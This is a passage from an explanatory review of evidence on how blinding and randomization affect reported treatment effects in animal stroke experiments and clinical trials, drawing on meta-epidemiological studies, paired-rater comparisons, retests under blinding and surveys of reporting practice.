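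Clinical trial results are a poor guide to the effect of blinding the surgeon in animal stroke studies, which is the safeguard linked to the most consistent difference in reported drug effects. The surgeon causes the animal's stroke and can make it larger or smaller, whereas a clinician treats a stroke that has already happened.

Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their findings and offer three explanations. Blinding may matter less than people believe, comparisons between trials may not measure its effect reliably, or the estimates may be too imprecise. They recommend that trials keep using blinding until someone has repeated the study.

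They expected other flaws in unblinded trials to make blinding look more important than it is, which would not explain a null result. But some confounding could work the other way. Pragmatic trials, which admit a broad range of patients and do little to control whether they take the treatment, may skip blinding more often and also find smaller benefits. This could hide a real exaggeration of benefits caused by the lack of blinding. The study also had to leave out meta-analyses in which every trial was blinded, and researchers may insist on blinding where they expect the most bias.

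### Where the question stands

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found 47 studies that compared blinded and unblinded trials. For outcomes with two possible results, such as recovered or not, the pooled ratio was 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) for unblinded assessors and 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) for unblinded patients. For trials in which neither patients nor clinicians were blinded, it was 0.90, or 0.94 when they used only estimates adjusted for other features of the trials.

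Only one study gave an adjusted estimate for blinding assessors alone, a ratio of 1.04. It can be identified as MetaBLIND by its 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials. The larger pooled estimate for assessors therefore comes from studies that mostly did not adjust for allocation concealment or anything else, and Pitre and colleagues judge nearly all of the 47 studies to be at high risk of bias.

Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, reached firmer conclusions from 41 studies. The ratio was 0.94 for inadequate random sequence generation, 0.92 for inadequate concealment, 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, and 0.36 for unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes. They rate the evidence on unblinded assessors as high-certainty.

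The 0.36 is far below MetaBLIND's 0.91, and it probably comes from a small review that Moustgaard and colleagues mention. The review covered 12 trials, mostly of interest to complementary medicine, that each randomized patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. Lack of blinding inflated the effect by 0.56 standard deviations. The usual conversion multiplies this by π/√3, or about 1.81, to get the logarithm of an odds ratio, and e^(−0.56 × 1.81) is 0.36. If that is the source, the estimate avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between trials, but it may not apply to other kinds of treatment.

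Other reviews fall between these results. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* covers 80 studies and counts how many found significantly larger benefits when a safeguard was missing or unclear. For outcomes with two possible results, 11 of 18 studies did for concealment, 5 of 15 for double-blinding and 3 of 14 for sequence generation. For subjective outcomes, the counts were 5 of 6 for concealment and 4 of 5 for double-blinding. This method undercounts small effects because a study may be too small to detect them. In nutrition research, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* reports a ratio of 0.95 (0.91 to 1.00), based on relative risks instead of odds, for trials with poor or unclear blinding of patients and staff.

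Poor randomization or concealment in clinical trials probably exaggerates odds ratios by less than 10% on average. Unblinded assessment probably exaggerates effects on subjective outcomes, but MetaBLIND, which identified who was blinded most carefully, did not detect this. A 10% exaggeration is still enough to matter for a drug whose true benefit is small.

### A gap with no bias behind it

Suppose a stroke drug reduces infarct volume by 45% when given one hour after the stroke and by 25% when given after three hours. Randomization makes no difference to either figure. Twenty studies have tested the drug, and the laboratories that randomize also tend to treat later, to imitate clinical practice.

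| | Studies treating at 1 hour (45% benefit) | Studies treating at 3 hours (25% benefit) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 2 | 8 | 29% |
| Not randomized | 8 | 2 | 41% |

On average, non-randomized studies report benefits 12 percentage points larger than randomized studies do, entirely because of the delay.

The same kind of imbalance can hide a real bias. Suppose that failing to randomize now adds 10 points to the reported benefit, and that most of the randomized studies treat early while most of the non-randomized ones treat late. Eight randomized studies treat early and find a 45% benefit, and two treat late and find 25%, for an average of 41%. Two non-randomized studies treat early and find 55%, and eight treat late and find 35%, for an average of 39%. Each non-randomized study exaggerates the benefit by 10 points, yet as a group they look slightly conservative. An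 imbalance like this could explain the reversed gaps for estrogen or tirilazad, though nobody has shown that it does.

In both examples, a reviewer can find the true difference between randomized and non-randomized studies by comparing those with the same treatment delay. At one hour in the first example, both show a 45% effect. Meta-regression makes a similar comparison for many features at once. It fits an equation that predicts each experiment's result from features such as delay, dose and species, and estimates how much randomization adds after accounting for the others.

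Adjusting for treatment delay requires randomized and non-randomized studies with the same delays, and accurate records of those delays. If every randomized study treated at three hours and every other study at one hour, no calculation could separate the effect of randomization from that of delay. If the benefit falls by 10 points per hour and reviewers record only "up to three hours", the randomized studies in that category might average 2.5 hours and the others 1.5. A 10-point gap caused by delay alone would then remain after the adjustment.

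Adjusting for delay does not account for other differences between studies. Laboratories that randomize may have more experienced surgeons, use older animals or give lower doses, and papers often do not give enough detail for reviewers to record these differences. The nine papers on NXY-059 are also too few to adjust for more than about one feature. Even MetaBLIND adjusted for concealment, missing data and trial size one at a time, because adjusting for them together was not feasible.

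Laboratories differ greatly in the size of the infarcts in their untreated animals, but adjusting for this would remove part of the bias that the reviewers were trying to measure, because an unblinded surgeon who leaves the filament in longer in the untreated mice makes their infarcts larger.

### Features that go together

Clinical trials that use one safeguard tend to use others. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Trials that reported blinding the patients had 75 times the odds of also reporting blinded assessors, so it is very hard to tell which of the two matters.

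In *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, Brown, Msaouel and colleagues (2025) examined 237 trials that measured how long patients lived before their cancer progressed. In 111 of them, blinded reviewers at a central office judged progression for the main analysis. These trials were more likely to meet their main goal than the others, with 1.84 times the odds (1.06 to 3.18), which is the opposite of what we would expect if blinding removes exaggeration.

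Brown and colleagues suggest that trials with blinded central review may have succeeded more often because they were better overall or had different sponsors. Central review may also measure progression more consistently, which makes a real benefit easier to detect. Reviewer bias toward new drugs is an unlikely explanation. Neither blinding nor central review alone was related to success. Successful trials also had about three times the odds of stating clearly who assessed progression and whether the assessors were blinded, so trials that omit this information are not a neutral comparison group.

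Reviewers of animal studies usually count unreported safeguards as absent, which can make the effect of omitting a safeguard look smaller than it is. Suppose failing to randomize adds 10 points to the reported benefit, a fifth of the papers that don't mention randomization did randomize, and a fifth of those that claim it did it improperly. Papers in the first group then overstate the benefit by 8 points on average, and those in the second by 2, so reviewers find a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Improper randomization is a realistic worry, since *Animal models of chemotherapy-induced peripheral neuropathy*, a review of nerve damage experiments, mentions a study that described its randomization as picking animals at random from the cage.

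According to *Advanced methods and implementations for the meta analyses* (2022), reviews of animal studies generally do not adequately account for the dependence between multiple results from the same study, or for features that vary together.

### What the experimenters hoped for

The average bias across studies reflects its typical size only when bias mostly pushes results in one direction. That is reasonable to expect when a laboratory tests its own drug against an inert vehicle, but less so when researchers are checking a competitor's claim or using an established drug as the comparison for a new compound. If three-quarters of unblinded laboratories inflate the benefit by 8 points and the rest, hoping for a failure, shrink it by 8, the average bias is 4 points although every result is off by 8.

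Moustgaard and colleagues excluded 28 meta-analyses in which they could not tell which treatment was the experimental one. They analyzed outcomes where investigators hoped for a benefit separately from side effects. Trials that were not double-blind made treatments look safer, with a ratio of 0.64 (0.38 to 1.04) for side effects, although the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

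*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found almost the same result, a ratio of 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) for trials that did not blind the participants. Its analysis grouped trials by type of drug, comparison treatment and dose, which removes some of the likely confounding. If the gap is due to bias, the investigators' wish for a safe drug seems to have outweighed any tendency of patients to report more side effects when they know they are taking a drug.

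Reviews of animal studies outside stroke have also found that randomized or blinded experiments can report smaller or larger effects. *From a mouse* reviewed 427 studies of Alzheimer's treatments in mice and found that randomized and blinded experiments reported smaller effects overall. This pattern was stronger in behavioral tests than in measurements of brain pathology, as one would expect, but for pathology the randomized experiments reported larger benefits. The reviewers could not explain the larger benefits, which may reflect researchers' hopes, some other feature of the randomized experiments, or chance.

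Pooling these outcomes can hide a real bias. If unblinded assessment inflates behavior scores by 12 points but does not affect infarct volume measurements, and a quarter of the pooled results are behavior scores, the average gap is 3 points. Analyzing the outcomes separately helps but leaves fewer studies in each group. MetaBLIND's group of highly subjective outcomes had only eight meta-analyses with 77 trials.

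Concealing the next assignment affects which patients enter each group, so its effect should not depend on whether the outcome is subjective. But older comparisons found larger gaps between trials with good and poor concealment when outcomes were subjective. Moustgaard and colleagues take this as a warning that such comparisons can be biased. Trials with poor concealment often lack blinding too, so some of the gap that reviewers attributed to concealment may be due to blinding.

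### How many experiments a comparison needs

The more results vary between experiments, the harder it is to detect a difference between randomized and non-randomized ones. Suppose a drug's reported benefit varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to randomization. With 29 experiments, nine of them randomized, a reviewer has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points. With 100 experiments, the difference must be about 12 points if 30 are randomized, and nearly 19 if only ten are. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 600 experiments, even with 30% of them randomized.

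Wang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the statistical performance of different approaches to meta-analysis*, tested this with simulations based on real stroke data. They used 3,116 experiments to build a model that predicted the benefit from 25 features of each experiment. They then generated artificial experiments with the same mix of features and added another feature whose true effect they chose. This let them count how often each statistical method detected the effect and how often it produced a false positive.

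Stratified meta-analysis, the usual comparison of group averages, produced many false positives with the normalized mean difference (NMD). With the standardized mean difference (SMD), it had very little power, so it usually missed real effects. Meta-regression produced few false positives with either measure and had more power with the NMD. Wang, Liao and colleagues found that reviewers using either method need at least 100 experiments unless the feature has a very large effect.

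They also added a hidden confounder, a feature that affected the results but was left out of the analysis. It produced a false effect only when the feature under study was much more common in experiments with the confounder than in those without it. This is mildly reassuring, because a slight tendency for randomized studies to treat later would distort the results little. The imbalance in the invented example, 80% against 20%, is large enough to mislead.

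The NXY-059 review by Macleod and colleagues compared group averages from 29 experiments using the NMD. Using the NMD with so few experiments is the combination most prone to false positives, which is another reason to distrust the review's very small P values. Reviews that cover many drugs have more power because they pool results across drugs, but pooling does not correct an unreliable difference found for one drug.

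Hirst and colleagues list 20 sets of stroke results on infarct volume, but only four include at least 100 comparisons: the reviews of tPA, stem cells, cooling and drugs that block nitric oxide production. Their randomization gaps are all between 0.00 and 0.13 standard deviations, and none runs in the unexpected direction. The largest gaps, in both directions, come from reviews with fewer than 25 comparisons, such as those of NXY-059 and estrogen. Four reviews are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that much of the disagreement between drugs is noise from small reviews, and that the underlying randomization gap is small or absent.

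## Direct tests: the same animals scored twice, and drugs retested under blinding

Laboratories that skip a safeguard may also differ in other ways, so comparisons between studies can't isolate the safeguard's effect. For blinded outcome assessment, researchers can avoid most of this problem by having two people score the same animals, one who knows the groups and one who doesn't. Differences in surgery, dose or delay then can't explain a difference between the two sets of scores.

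Scoring twice can't test the other safeguards. A surgeon can't operate on the same mouse once knowing its group and once not knowing it.

### The same animals, two raters

Bello, Krogsbøll and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of blinding of outcome assessors in animal model experiments*, searched for experiments that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors and pooled ten, with 2,450 animals. As in the clinical comparisons, a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect the researchers were investigating, whether benefit or harm.

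The pooled ratio was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.82), so on average the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 59%. Much of this exaggeration came from three pesticide experiments, whose ratio was 0.20 (0.07 to 0.59). The ratio for the other seven was 0.82 (0.57 to 1.17), which is compatible with no bias.

The seven are probably the better guide for stroke. A ratio of 0.82 converts to about 0.11 standard deviations. If infarcts vary as much as they did in Ström and colleagues' control groups of rats, that difference would add about 3 percentage points to a drug's apparent reduction in infarct volume. The interval runs from 9 points of exaggeration to 2 or 3 points of understatement.

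Even 3 points may overestimate the bias in infarct volume. Most of the outcomes that Bello and colleagues pooled were subjective, which makes them more like neurobehavioral scores than infarct volume. Hirst and colleagues also found no sign that unblinded studies exaggerate reductions in infarct volume. The pooled result therefore supports blinding the people who rate animals' movement more strongly than blinding those who trace brain slices.

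### The same patients, two raters

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 clinical trials with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, unblinded assessment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% (ratio of odds ratios 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment in 15 of the 21 trials.

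One trial had a strong result in the opposite direction. Its unblinded assessors favored the older, intravenous form of an eye infection drug over a new pill form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that these assessors expected the established treatment to do better. When the researchers reversed the direction of this trial's result, the pooled ratio fell to 0.57.

A year later, the same group pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013). The trials measured outcomes on scales, such as the severity of angina or wrinkles. The treatments improved scores by 0.34 standard deviations according to blinded assessors, and by a further 0.23 (0.06 to 0.40) according to unblinded assessors. The unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the effect by 68%, though the interval for this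 percentage is 14% to 230%.

The two reviews agree closely, since a ratio of 0.64 converts to about 0.25 standard deviations. But at least seven trials appear in both, so the second review only partly replicates the first. Neither review included a clearly objective outcome, such as death. Both found more bias when outcomes depended more on judgment. In the 2013 review, the gap was 0.29 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 for moderately subjective ones, but the moderately subjective group had only three trials and the trend was not significant.

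Blinded and unblinded raters can also differ in how they assess patients. In the trial with the largest gap in the 2013 review, 1.10 standard deviations, the doctor who had injected a wrinkle filler examined the patients in person, while the blinded raters looked at photographs. Photographs may show less improvement than a live examination. The average gap was 0.30 in the ten trials where the two raters used different procedures, and 0.09 in the six where they used the same procedure, with an interval that included zero (−0.06 to 0.24).

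Hróbjartsson and colleagues concluded that differences like these did not seem to influence their result. The intervals overlap, but the 0.09 comes closer to isolating the effect of blinding. It may be too low for trials in which the treating doctor does the scoring, because treating doctors probably have the strongest hopes and are the most likely to examine patients in person.

### Agreeing on most patients and still changing the result

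Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. A blinded assessor counts 30 treatment failures in the drug group and 40 in the placebo group, for an odds ratio of 0.64. A difference this size could easily be chance (P ≈ 0.14). An unblinded assessor scores the same patients and disagrees about 43 of them:

| | Failures, blinded assessor | Changed to success | Changed to failure | Failures, unblinded assessor |
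|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Placebo | 40 | 9 | 9 | 40 |

The two assessors agree on 157 of the 200 patients (78.5%). Most of their disagreements cancel out, leaving a net shift of five patients in the drug group, or 2.5% of the trial. This shift lowers the odds ratio from 0.64 to 0.50 and makes the result statistically significant (P ≈ 0.02).

The real trials were similar. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with data, and that reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their results. In one multiple sclerosis trial, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed it.

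The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, 35% fewer among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. Assessors who are lenient with everyone, but somewhat more lenient with treated patients, may not notice their bias.

So training raters to agree with each other doesn't solve the problem. The trial with the 1.10 gap used a wrinkle scale with a published agreement between observers of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

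### Ordinary rats with false labels

Scoring the same animals twice doesn't measure the effects of how an experimenter treated them before the scoring. Robert Rosenthal's experiments with students included those effects, because the students both trained the rats and recorded the results. Before the lever-pressing classes, Rosenthal ran a smaller experiment with Kermit Fode, then a graduate student, and they published it in 1963.

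Twelve students each ran five rats through a T-shaped maze ten times a day for five days. The rats all came from the same population, and according to Journey2Psychology's *The Large Effects of Dr. Robert Rosenthal* (2019), they differed only in whether their cages were labeled "Maze-Bright" or "Maze-Dull". The rats labeled bright averaged 2.32 correct runs a day, and those labeled dull averaged 1.54.

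This design varies only the experimenter's belief, so no drug, dose or difference between laboratories can explain the gap. As with the lever-pressing classes, though, the gap could come from either handling or scoring.

The famous result is less secure than it seems because each student handled five rats, so the comparison is effectively between two groups of six students.

Attempts to reproduce the effect of expectations have had mixed results. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, repeated a different experiment by Rosenthal and Fode, in which people rated photographs. Three groups of experimenters ran it under two conditions, with different information about what results to expect, and Chow found no sign that the expectations mattered. This is only indirect evidence about rat experiments, because rats need far more handling than people looking at photographs.

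A stroke laboratory could adapt the rat design by filling every syringe with saline and telling the surgeon that half contain a promising drug. Any difference in infarct volume between the two groups beyond chance would then come from what the surgeon did. This would directly test whether blinding the surgeon matters, which scoring the animals twice cannot do.

### Retesting NOX2

Another approach is to repeat a promising experiment with the safeguards in place and see whether the effect remains. Researchers in Maastricht and Würzburg did this for NOX2, an enzyme that produces reactive oxygen molecules. Nine earlier publications on mice bred without the gene had concluded that the enzyme contributed substantially to the infarct, by up to 60%. A study by some of the same researchers had found no effect.

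*A combined pre-clinical meta-analysis and randomized confirmatory trial approach* reviews the earlier literature and reports a new experiment. Of 13 earlier papers, four reported any blinding, and only two of those reported it for both treatment and assessment. None of the 13 described how the researchers had randomized. Only one earlier study had a good chance of detecting a 40% reduction in infarct size, and it was also the only one that found no effect.

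For the new experiment, the two laboratories operated on mice in random order and blinded both the surgery and the follow-up. They included females and older males as well as young males. After 24 hours, infarcts averaged 89 mm³ in 41 normal mice and 80 mm³ in 51 mice without the gene, a nonsignificant reduction of 10%. Neurological scores and grip strength did not differ significantly either.

The interval calculated from the published means and standard deviations runs from infarcts about 25% smaller to 4% larger. This rules out a 40% reduction, the smallest the researchers considered worth pursuing, but not a 20% reduction. Adult males without the gene had infarcts 25% smaller (P = 0.04), though this was one of several subgroups. When the researchers added their results to the earlier literature, the pooled improvement in neurological scores fell from 0.67 to 0.37 standard deviations and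 was no longer significant.

Blinding may have contributed to the smaller effect, but the earlier experiments were also small, which could explain much of it. Several had only five mice per group. If the standard deviation of infarct size is 30% of the mean, an experiment that small reaches statistical significance only when the observed reduction is about 44% or more. If laboratories mostly published significant results, published effects would be large even if every surgeon and rater had been blinded. The researchers found signs that small studies with unfavorable results were missing from the literature.

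Randomization was also more limited here than in a drug experiment, because the laboratories could not randomly assign which mice lacked the gene. They could only randomize the order of surgery, so any other difference between the two lines of mice would remain.

### Six treatments in six laboratories

The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) retested treatments on a much larger scale. *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates* (2023) describes a randomized, blinded trial with 2,615 animals in five groups: young mice, young rats, aging mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure. Half were female. All had the filament operation, with blood flow restored after an hour to imitate a doctor removing a patient's clot.

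Peer reviewers chose the six candidates, which *Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* lists with their mechanisms:

| Candidate | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|
| Uric acid | Neutralizes reactive oxygen and nitrogen molecules |
| Tocilizumab | Blocks interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal |
| Veliparib | Blocks an enzyme involved in DNA repair |
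| Fingolimod | Keeps certain white blood cells in lymph tissue |
| Fasudil | Blocks an enzyme called Rho-kinase |
| Remote ischemic conditioning | Briefly stops blood flow to a limb to trigger the release of protective substances |

*Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network kept people from knowing which group each animal was in. A coordinating center at the University of Southern California assigned the animals at random, balancing the groups by laboratory, sex and type of animal. It packed the drugs and their saline placebos in identical coded vials. Each animal wore a bar-coded ear tag from the day it arrived, so that no laboratory could drop one unnoticed.

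The laboratories filmed the behavioral tests, and raters at other laboratories scored the videos without knowing the treatment or where the video came from. The main outcome was the corner test after 30 days. A stroke on one side of the brain makes an animal favor one direction, so the test records which way it turns when it reaches a corner. Three people scored each corner-test video. Their agreement was 0.73, which Lamb and colleagues judged good but not good enough to rely on fewer raters. Software measured the infarcts on brain scans.

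Remote ischemic conditioning is a physical procedure that needed its own control group, so the network could not blind the people performing it.

SPAN's statisticians analyzed the results after each of four stages and dropped treatments that looked futile. They dropped none after the first stage, three after the second and two after the third. Only uric acid remained, and it passed the threshold they had set in advance for declaring a treatment effective.

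Uric acid's success was narrow, as it showed no sign of benefit on the secondary outcomes, and the investigators recommended more animal studies before trials in patients (Medical Xpress, 2023). *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025) reports that the benefit held across different kinds of animals. An earlier trial in patients had found no overall effect, although in an unplanned analysis of 45 patients who also had their clots removed, those given uric acid did better. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* mentions plans for a new trial in such patients.

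SPAN lost many animals despite blinding, and more than half of its aging mice died. Lynch and colleagues report that 60% of the 1,772 mice that survived surgery had a second brain scan around day 30, so the late infarct measurements come from the hardier animals.

### Why retests can't isolate blinding

SPAN did not run the same experiment unblinded for comparison, so its elimination of five treatments does not show how much poor blinding had inflated earlier results. SPAN also used more animals than a typical study, both sexes, older and sicker animals, several laboratories and a 30-day outcome, and it published its results whether or not they were favorable. Any of these could shrink an effect.

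Remote ischemic conditioning shows how much the other choices can matter. SPAN had dropped the treatment, but *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports a benefit in a second randomized trial, run in seven laboratories with concealed allocation and blinded outcome assessment. Among 164 rats and mice, 55% of the treated animals had a good outcome, compared with 36% of the controls (P = 0.009).

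Both trials used blinded raters, so blinded scoring can't explain their different results. The second trial scored the animals after 48 hours rather than 30 days, and used a combined neurological score instead of the corner test. SPAN's staff knew which animals had received conditioning, and if that knowledge had any effect, it should have made the treatment look better.

SPAN's archived videos could support a cleaner test of how group labels affect scoring. Raters could rescore the videos with true or false labels attached, and any change in the drug effect would come from the labels.

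### Why paired scoring and comparisons between studies disagree

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier meta-epidemiological studies, reports conflicting results for unblinded assessors. Comparisons between trials gave a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), or no bias. Comparisons within trials gave ratios of 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes and 0.73 for time-to-event outcomes, and a difference of 0.23 standard deviations for scales.

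The table shows the main results on one scale, using the same rough conversion for odds ratios. Positive numbers mean unblinded assessors reported larger effects.

| Comparison | Outcomes | Gap in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same animals, all ten experiments (Bello) | Mostly subjective | 0.49 (0.11 to 0.89) |
| Same animals, without the pesticide experiments (Bello) | Mostly subjective | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |
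| Same patients (Hróbjartsson, 2012) | Two-way | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47) |
| Same patients (Hróbjartsson, 2013) | Scales | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Different trials (MetaBLIND) | Subjective | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| Different animal studies (Hirst) | Behavior scores | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |

Part of the conflict arises because the 1.01 in the review combines subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, which an assessor can hardly misjudge. But MetaBLIND found no gap for subjective outcomes alone, so this can't be the whole explanation. Chance is a possible explanation but a weak one, because if the true gap were the same in MetaBLIND and the 2012 review, results this far apart would occur only about 4% of the time.

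The trials that used both kinds of assessor may be unusual. Investigators may add a blinded assessor because they expect bias, and the unblinded assessor is often the doctor who gave the treatment. An unblinded assessor in an ordinary trial might have less at stake. Differences in the two assessors' procedures could also have widened the gap between their scores, as the wrinkle trial suggests.

Confounding and unreported blinding could hide a real bias in comparisons between trials. Pitre and colleagues rate the within-trial evidence on binary outcomes as moderate certainty and the between-trial evidence as low certainty. The within-trial results deserve more weight on whether knowing the treatment changes how people score subjective outcomes, but they are a poorer guide to how much bias an average unblinded trial contains.

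The conflict is smaller in animals. Without the pesticide experiments, the estimate from scoring the same animals twice is 0.11 standard deviations. Its interval easily includes the 0.06 that Hirst and colleagues found for behavior scores by comparing different studies. Both are small next to the effects stroke researchers usually report, such as the 1.66 standard deviations by which NXY-059 appeared to improve movement.

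## What laboratories report and what they do

The comparisons across stroke drugs sort experiments by what their papers report. Crossley and colleagues treat unreported safeguards as absent, a rule they call "guilty until proved innocent".

Others make the same assumption without saying so. Kilkenny, Parsons and colleagues (2009), in *Survey of the Quality of Experimental Design, Statistical Analysis and Reporting*, read 271 British and American papers on rats, mice and primates, nearly all published between 2003 and 2005. Only 12% reported random allocation. The abstract states that the rest "did not use randomisation", although the survey could establish only that they did not report it.

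### What Swiss researchers say they do

For *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, Reichlin, Vogt and Würbel (2016) emailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 1,891 people registered as working on current animal experiments in Switzerland, in every field. It asked which safeguards they normally used and which they had reported in their latest paper. Of the 302 people who completed it, about three-quarters worked mainly with mice or rats.

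| Safeguard | Normally use it | Reported it in full in latest paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome chosen in advance | 90% | 78% |
| Randomization | 86% | 44% |
| Rules for including and excluding animals | 84% | 45% |
| Statistical analysis plan | 82% | 71% |
| Sample-size calculation | 69% | 18% |
| Blinded outcome assessment | 47% | 27% |

Both columns make the respondents' practices look slightly better than they are. The first includes people who answered "depends", so fewer than 86% always randomize. The second leaves out people who gave no answer, had not published yet or thought the safeguard did not apply to their latest paper. Of all 302 respondents, 87 (29%) said they had fully reported randomization, and 49 (16%) said they had fully reported blinded assessment.

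Vogt and colleagues, from the same group in Bern, found randomization in only 17% of the papers they examined for another 2016 study. That is well below both the 86% who say they normally randomize and the 44% who say they reported it.

The respondents probably overstated what they do. The clearest sign is that 18% said they had reported a sample-size calculation in their latest paper, while the systematic reviews that Reichlin and colleagues cite found such calculations in 0.5% of papers on average, and in no more than 3% in any review. Only 16% of those invited completed the questionnaire, and researchers who care about rigor may have been more willing to do so. Some respondents may also have used the safeguards incorrectly, since they did rather poorly when asked which measures work against six kinds of bias.

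Papers probably understate how often laboratories use these safeguards. When survey respondents had left a safeguard out of their latest paper, the most common reason they gave was that reporting it was "not necessary". Others said that reporting it was not common. Sena and colleagues add limited space and editorial policy as possible reasons. The ARRIVE guidelines, a checklist of what papers on animal experiments should report, came out in 2010, and more than 1,000 journals had endorsed them by 2016. Of the respondents whose latest paper had appeared in one of those journals, 51% had never heard of the guidelines.

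The true share of Swiss researchers who randomize is somewhere between 17% and 86%. This range is too wide to tell whether experiments are usually unrandomized when the paper does not mention randomization.

### Picking a mouse from the cage

When CAMARADES surveyed researchers about their stroke experiments, some counted picking animals "at random from the cage" as randomization. A researcher's truthful answer that animals were randomized can therefore still mislead.

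The same practice appears in *A cross-laboratory preclinical study on the effectiveness of interleukin-1 receptor antagonist*, a joint experiment by five European laboratories. Budapest, Kuopio and Manchester assigned animals using computer-generated random numbers, and Caen used a randomization table drawn up before the study. Lübeck selected animals at random from their cages and gave each one treatment A or B. If the five laboratories had published separately and written only "animals were randomized", readers could not have distinguished Lübeck's method from the others.

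*Reporting animal research*, a guide to the second version of ARRIVE, warns that statistical tests are not valid on groups formed without true randomization. A significance test calculates how often chance assignment alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed, and this calculation requires that every possible assignment was equally likely.

Suppose a drug has no effect, and a cage holds four mice that will have infarcts of 40, 50, 60 and 70 mm³. The slower the mouse, the larger its infarct will be. If a computer randomly picks two mice to get the drug, the difference between the groups is zero on average. If an experimenter reaches into the cage and puts the first two mice caught in the vehicle group, those will tend to be the two slowest. The vehicle mice then average 65 mm³ and the drug mice 45 mm³, so the drug appears to reduce damage by 31%. If the experimenter fills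 the drug group first, the drug appears to increase damage by 44%.

Using more cages would not help, because the experimenter would repeat the error in each one. The link between speed and infarct size is invented, but randomization protects against such links even when the experimenter has not thought of them.

Labeling the treatments A and B, as Lübeck did, prevents the person catching the mice from saving the healthy ones for the drug, as long as they don't know which letter it is. The order in which they catch the mice could still affect the results if they usually give A first.

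### Reporting rates then and now

Stroke researchers now report some safeguards much more often than they used to. The table compares the six reviews that Sena and colleagues summarized in 2007 with the 34 papers on hydrogen sulfide that Emre Aydıngöz and colleagues reviewed in 2024.

| Papers that reported | Six reviews, 2007 | Hydrogen sulfide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 36% | 65% |
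| Blinded surgery | 11% | 3% |
| Blinded outcome assessment | 29% | 50% |
| Sample-size calculation | 3% | 0% |

The first column does not show the large differences between drugs. Across four stroke reviews from 2005 and 2006 listed by van der Worp and colleagues, the share of papers reporting randomization ranged from 7% to 42%, and the share reporting blinded assessment from 4% to 40%. The second column covers a single kind of drug. The reviewers set no limit on publication dates, so it mixes old papers with new ones, and the rate among the most recent papers may be higher than 65%.

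Blinded surgery has not become more common, although it is the safeguard most consistently linked to smaller effects. The apparent fall from 11% to 3% of papers may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 11%, there would be about a 10% chance of finding blinded surgery in at most one of 34 papers. Four of the eight later papers on interleukin-1 receptor antagonist reported it, so some laboratories have taken it up.

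Danish research shows a similar pattern across all fields. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting quality in preclinical animal experimental research in 2009 and 2018*, randomly sampled 250 papers from each year, all with at least one author at a Danish university. The share of papers reporting randomization rose from 24.0% to 40.8%, and the share reporting blinded outcome assessment rose from 23.6% to 38.0%.

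The share of papers that claimed the experimenters were blinded during the experiment fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.6%. The share that reported whether they were blinded rose from 2.4% to 4.4%, but that count by Kousholt and colleagues includes papers that said the experiment was not blinded, as seven of the 11 did in 2018.

In a random sample of life-science papers, Currie, Churilov and colleagues found that authors reported randomization significantly less often in high-impact journals.

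### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a drug reduces infarct volume by 20% in experiments that randomize and by 40% in those that don't. Reviewers collect 40 papers that report randomization and 100 that don't mention it. If the 40 experiments were randomized and the 100 were not, the reviewers will find the true gap of 20 percentage points.

If 30 of the 100 studies that don't report randomization did randomize, those 100 average 34% (30 at 20% and 70 at 40%), and the gap falls to 14 points. If it is also true that 10 of the 40 studies that report randomization did not randomize, those 40 average 25%, and the gap falls to 9 points.

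| | Randomized | Not randomized | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 papers that do not mention randomization | 30 | 70 | 34% |
| 40 papers that claim randomization | 30 | 10 | 25% |

In general,

apparent gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of silent papers that did randomize and b is the share of claims that are false. Here the apparent gap is 20 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.25) = 9.

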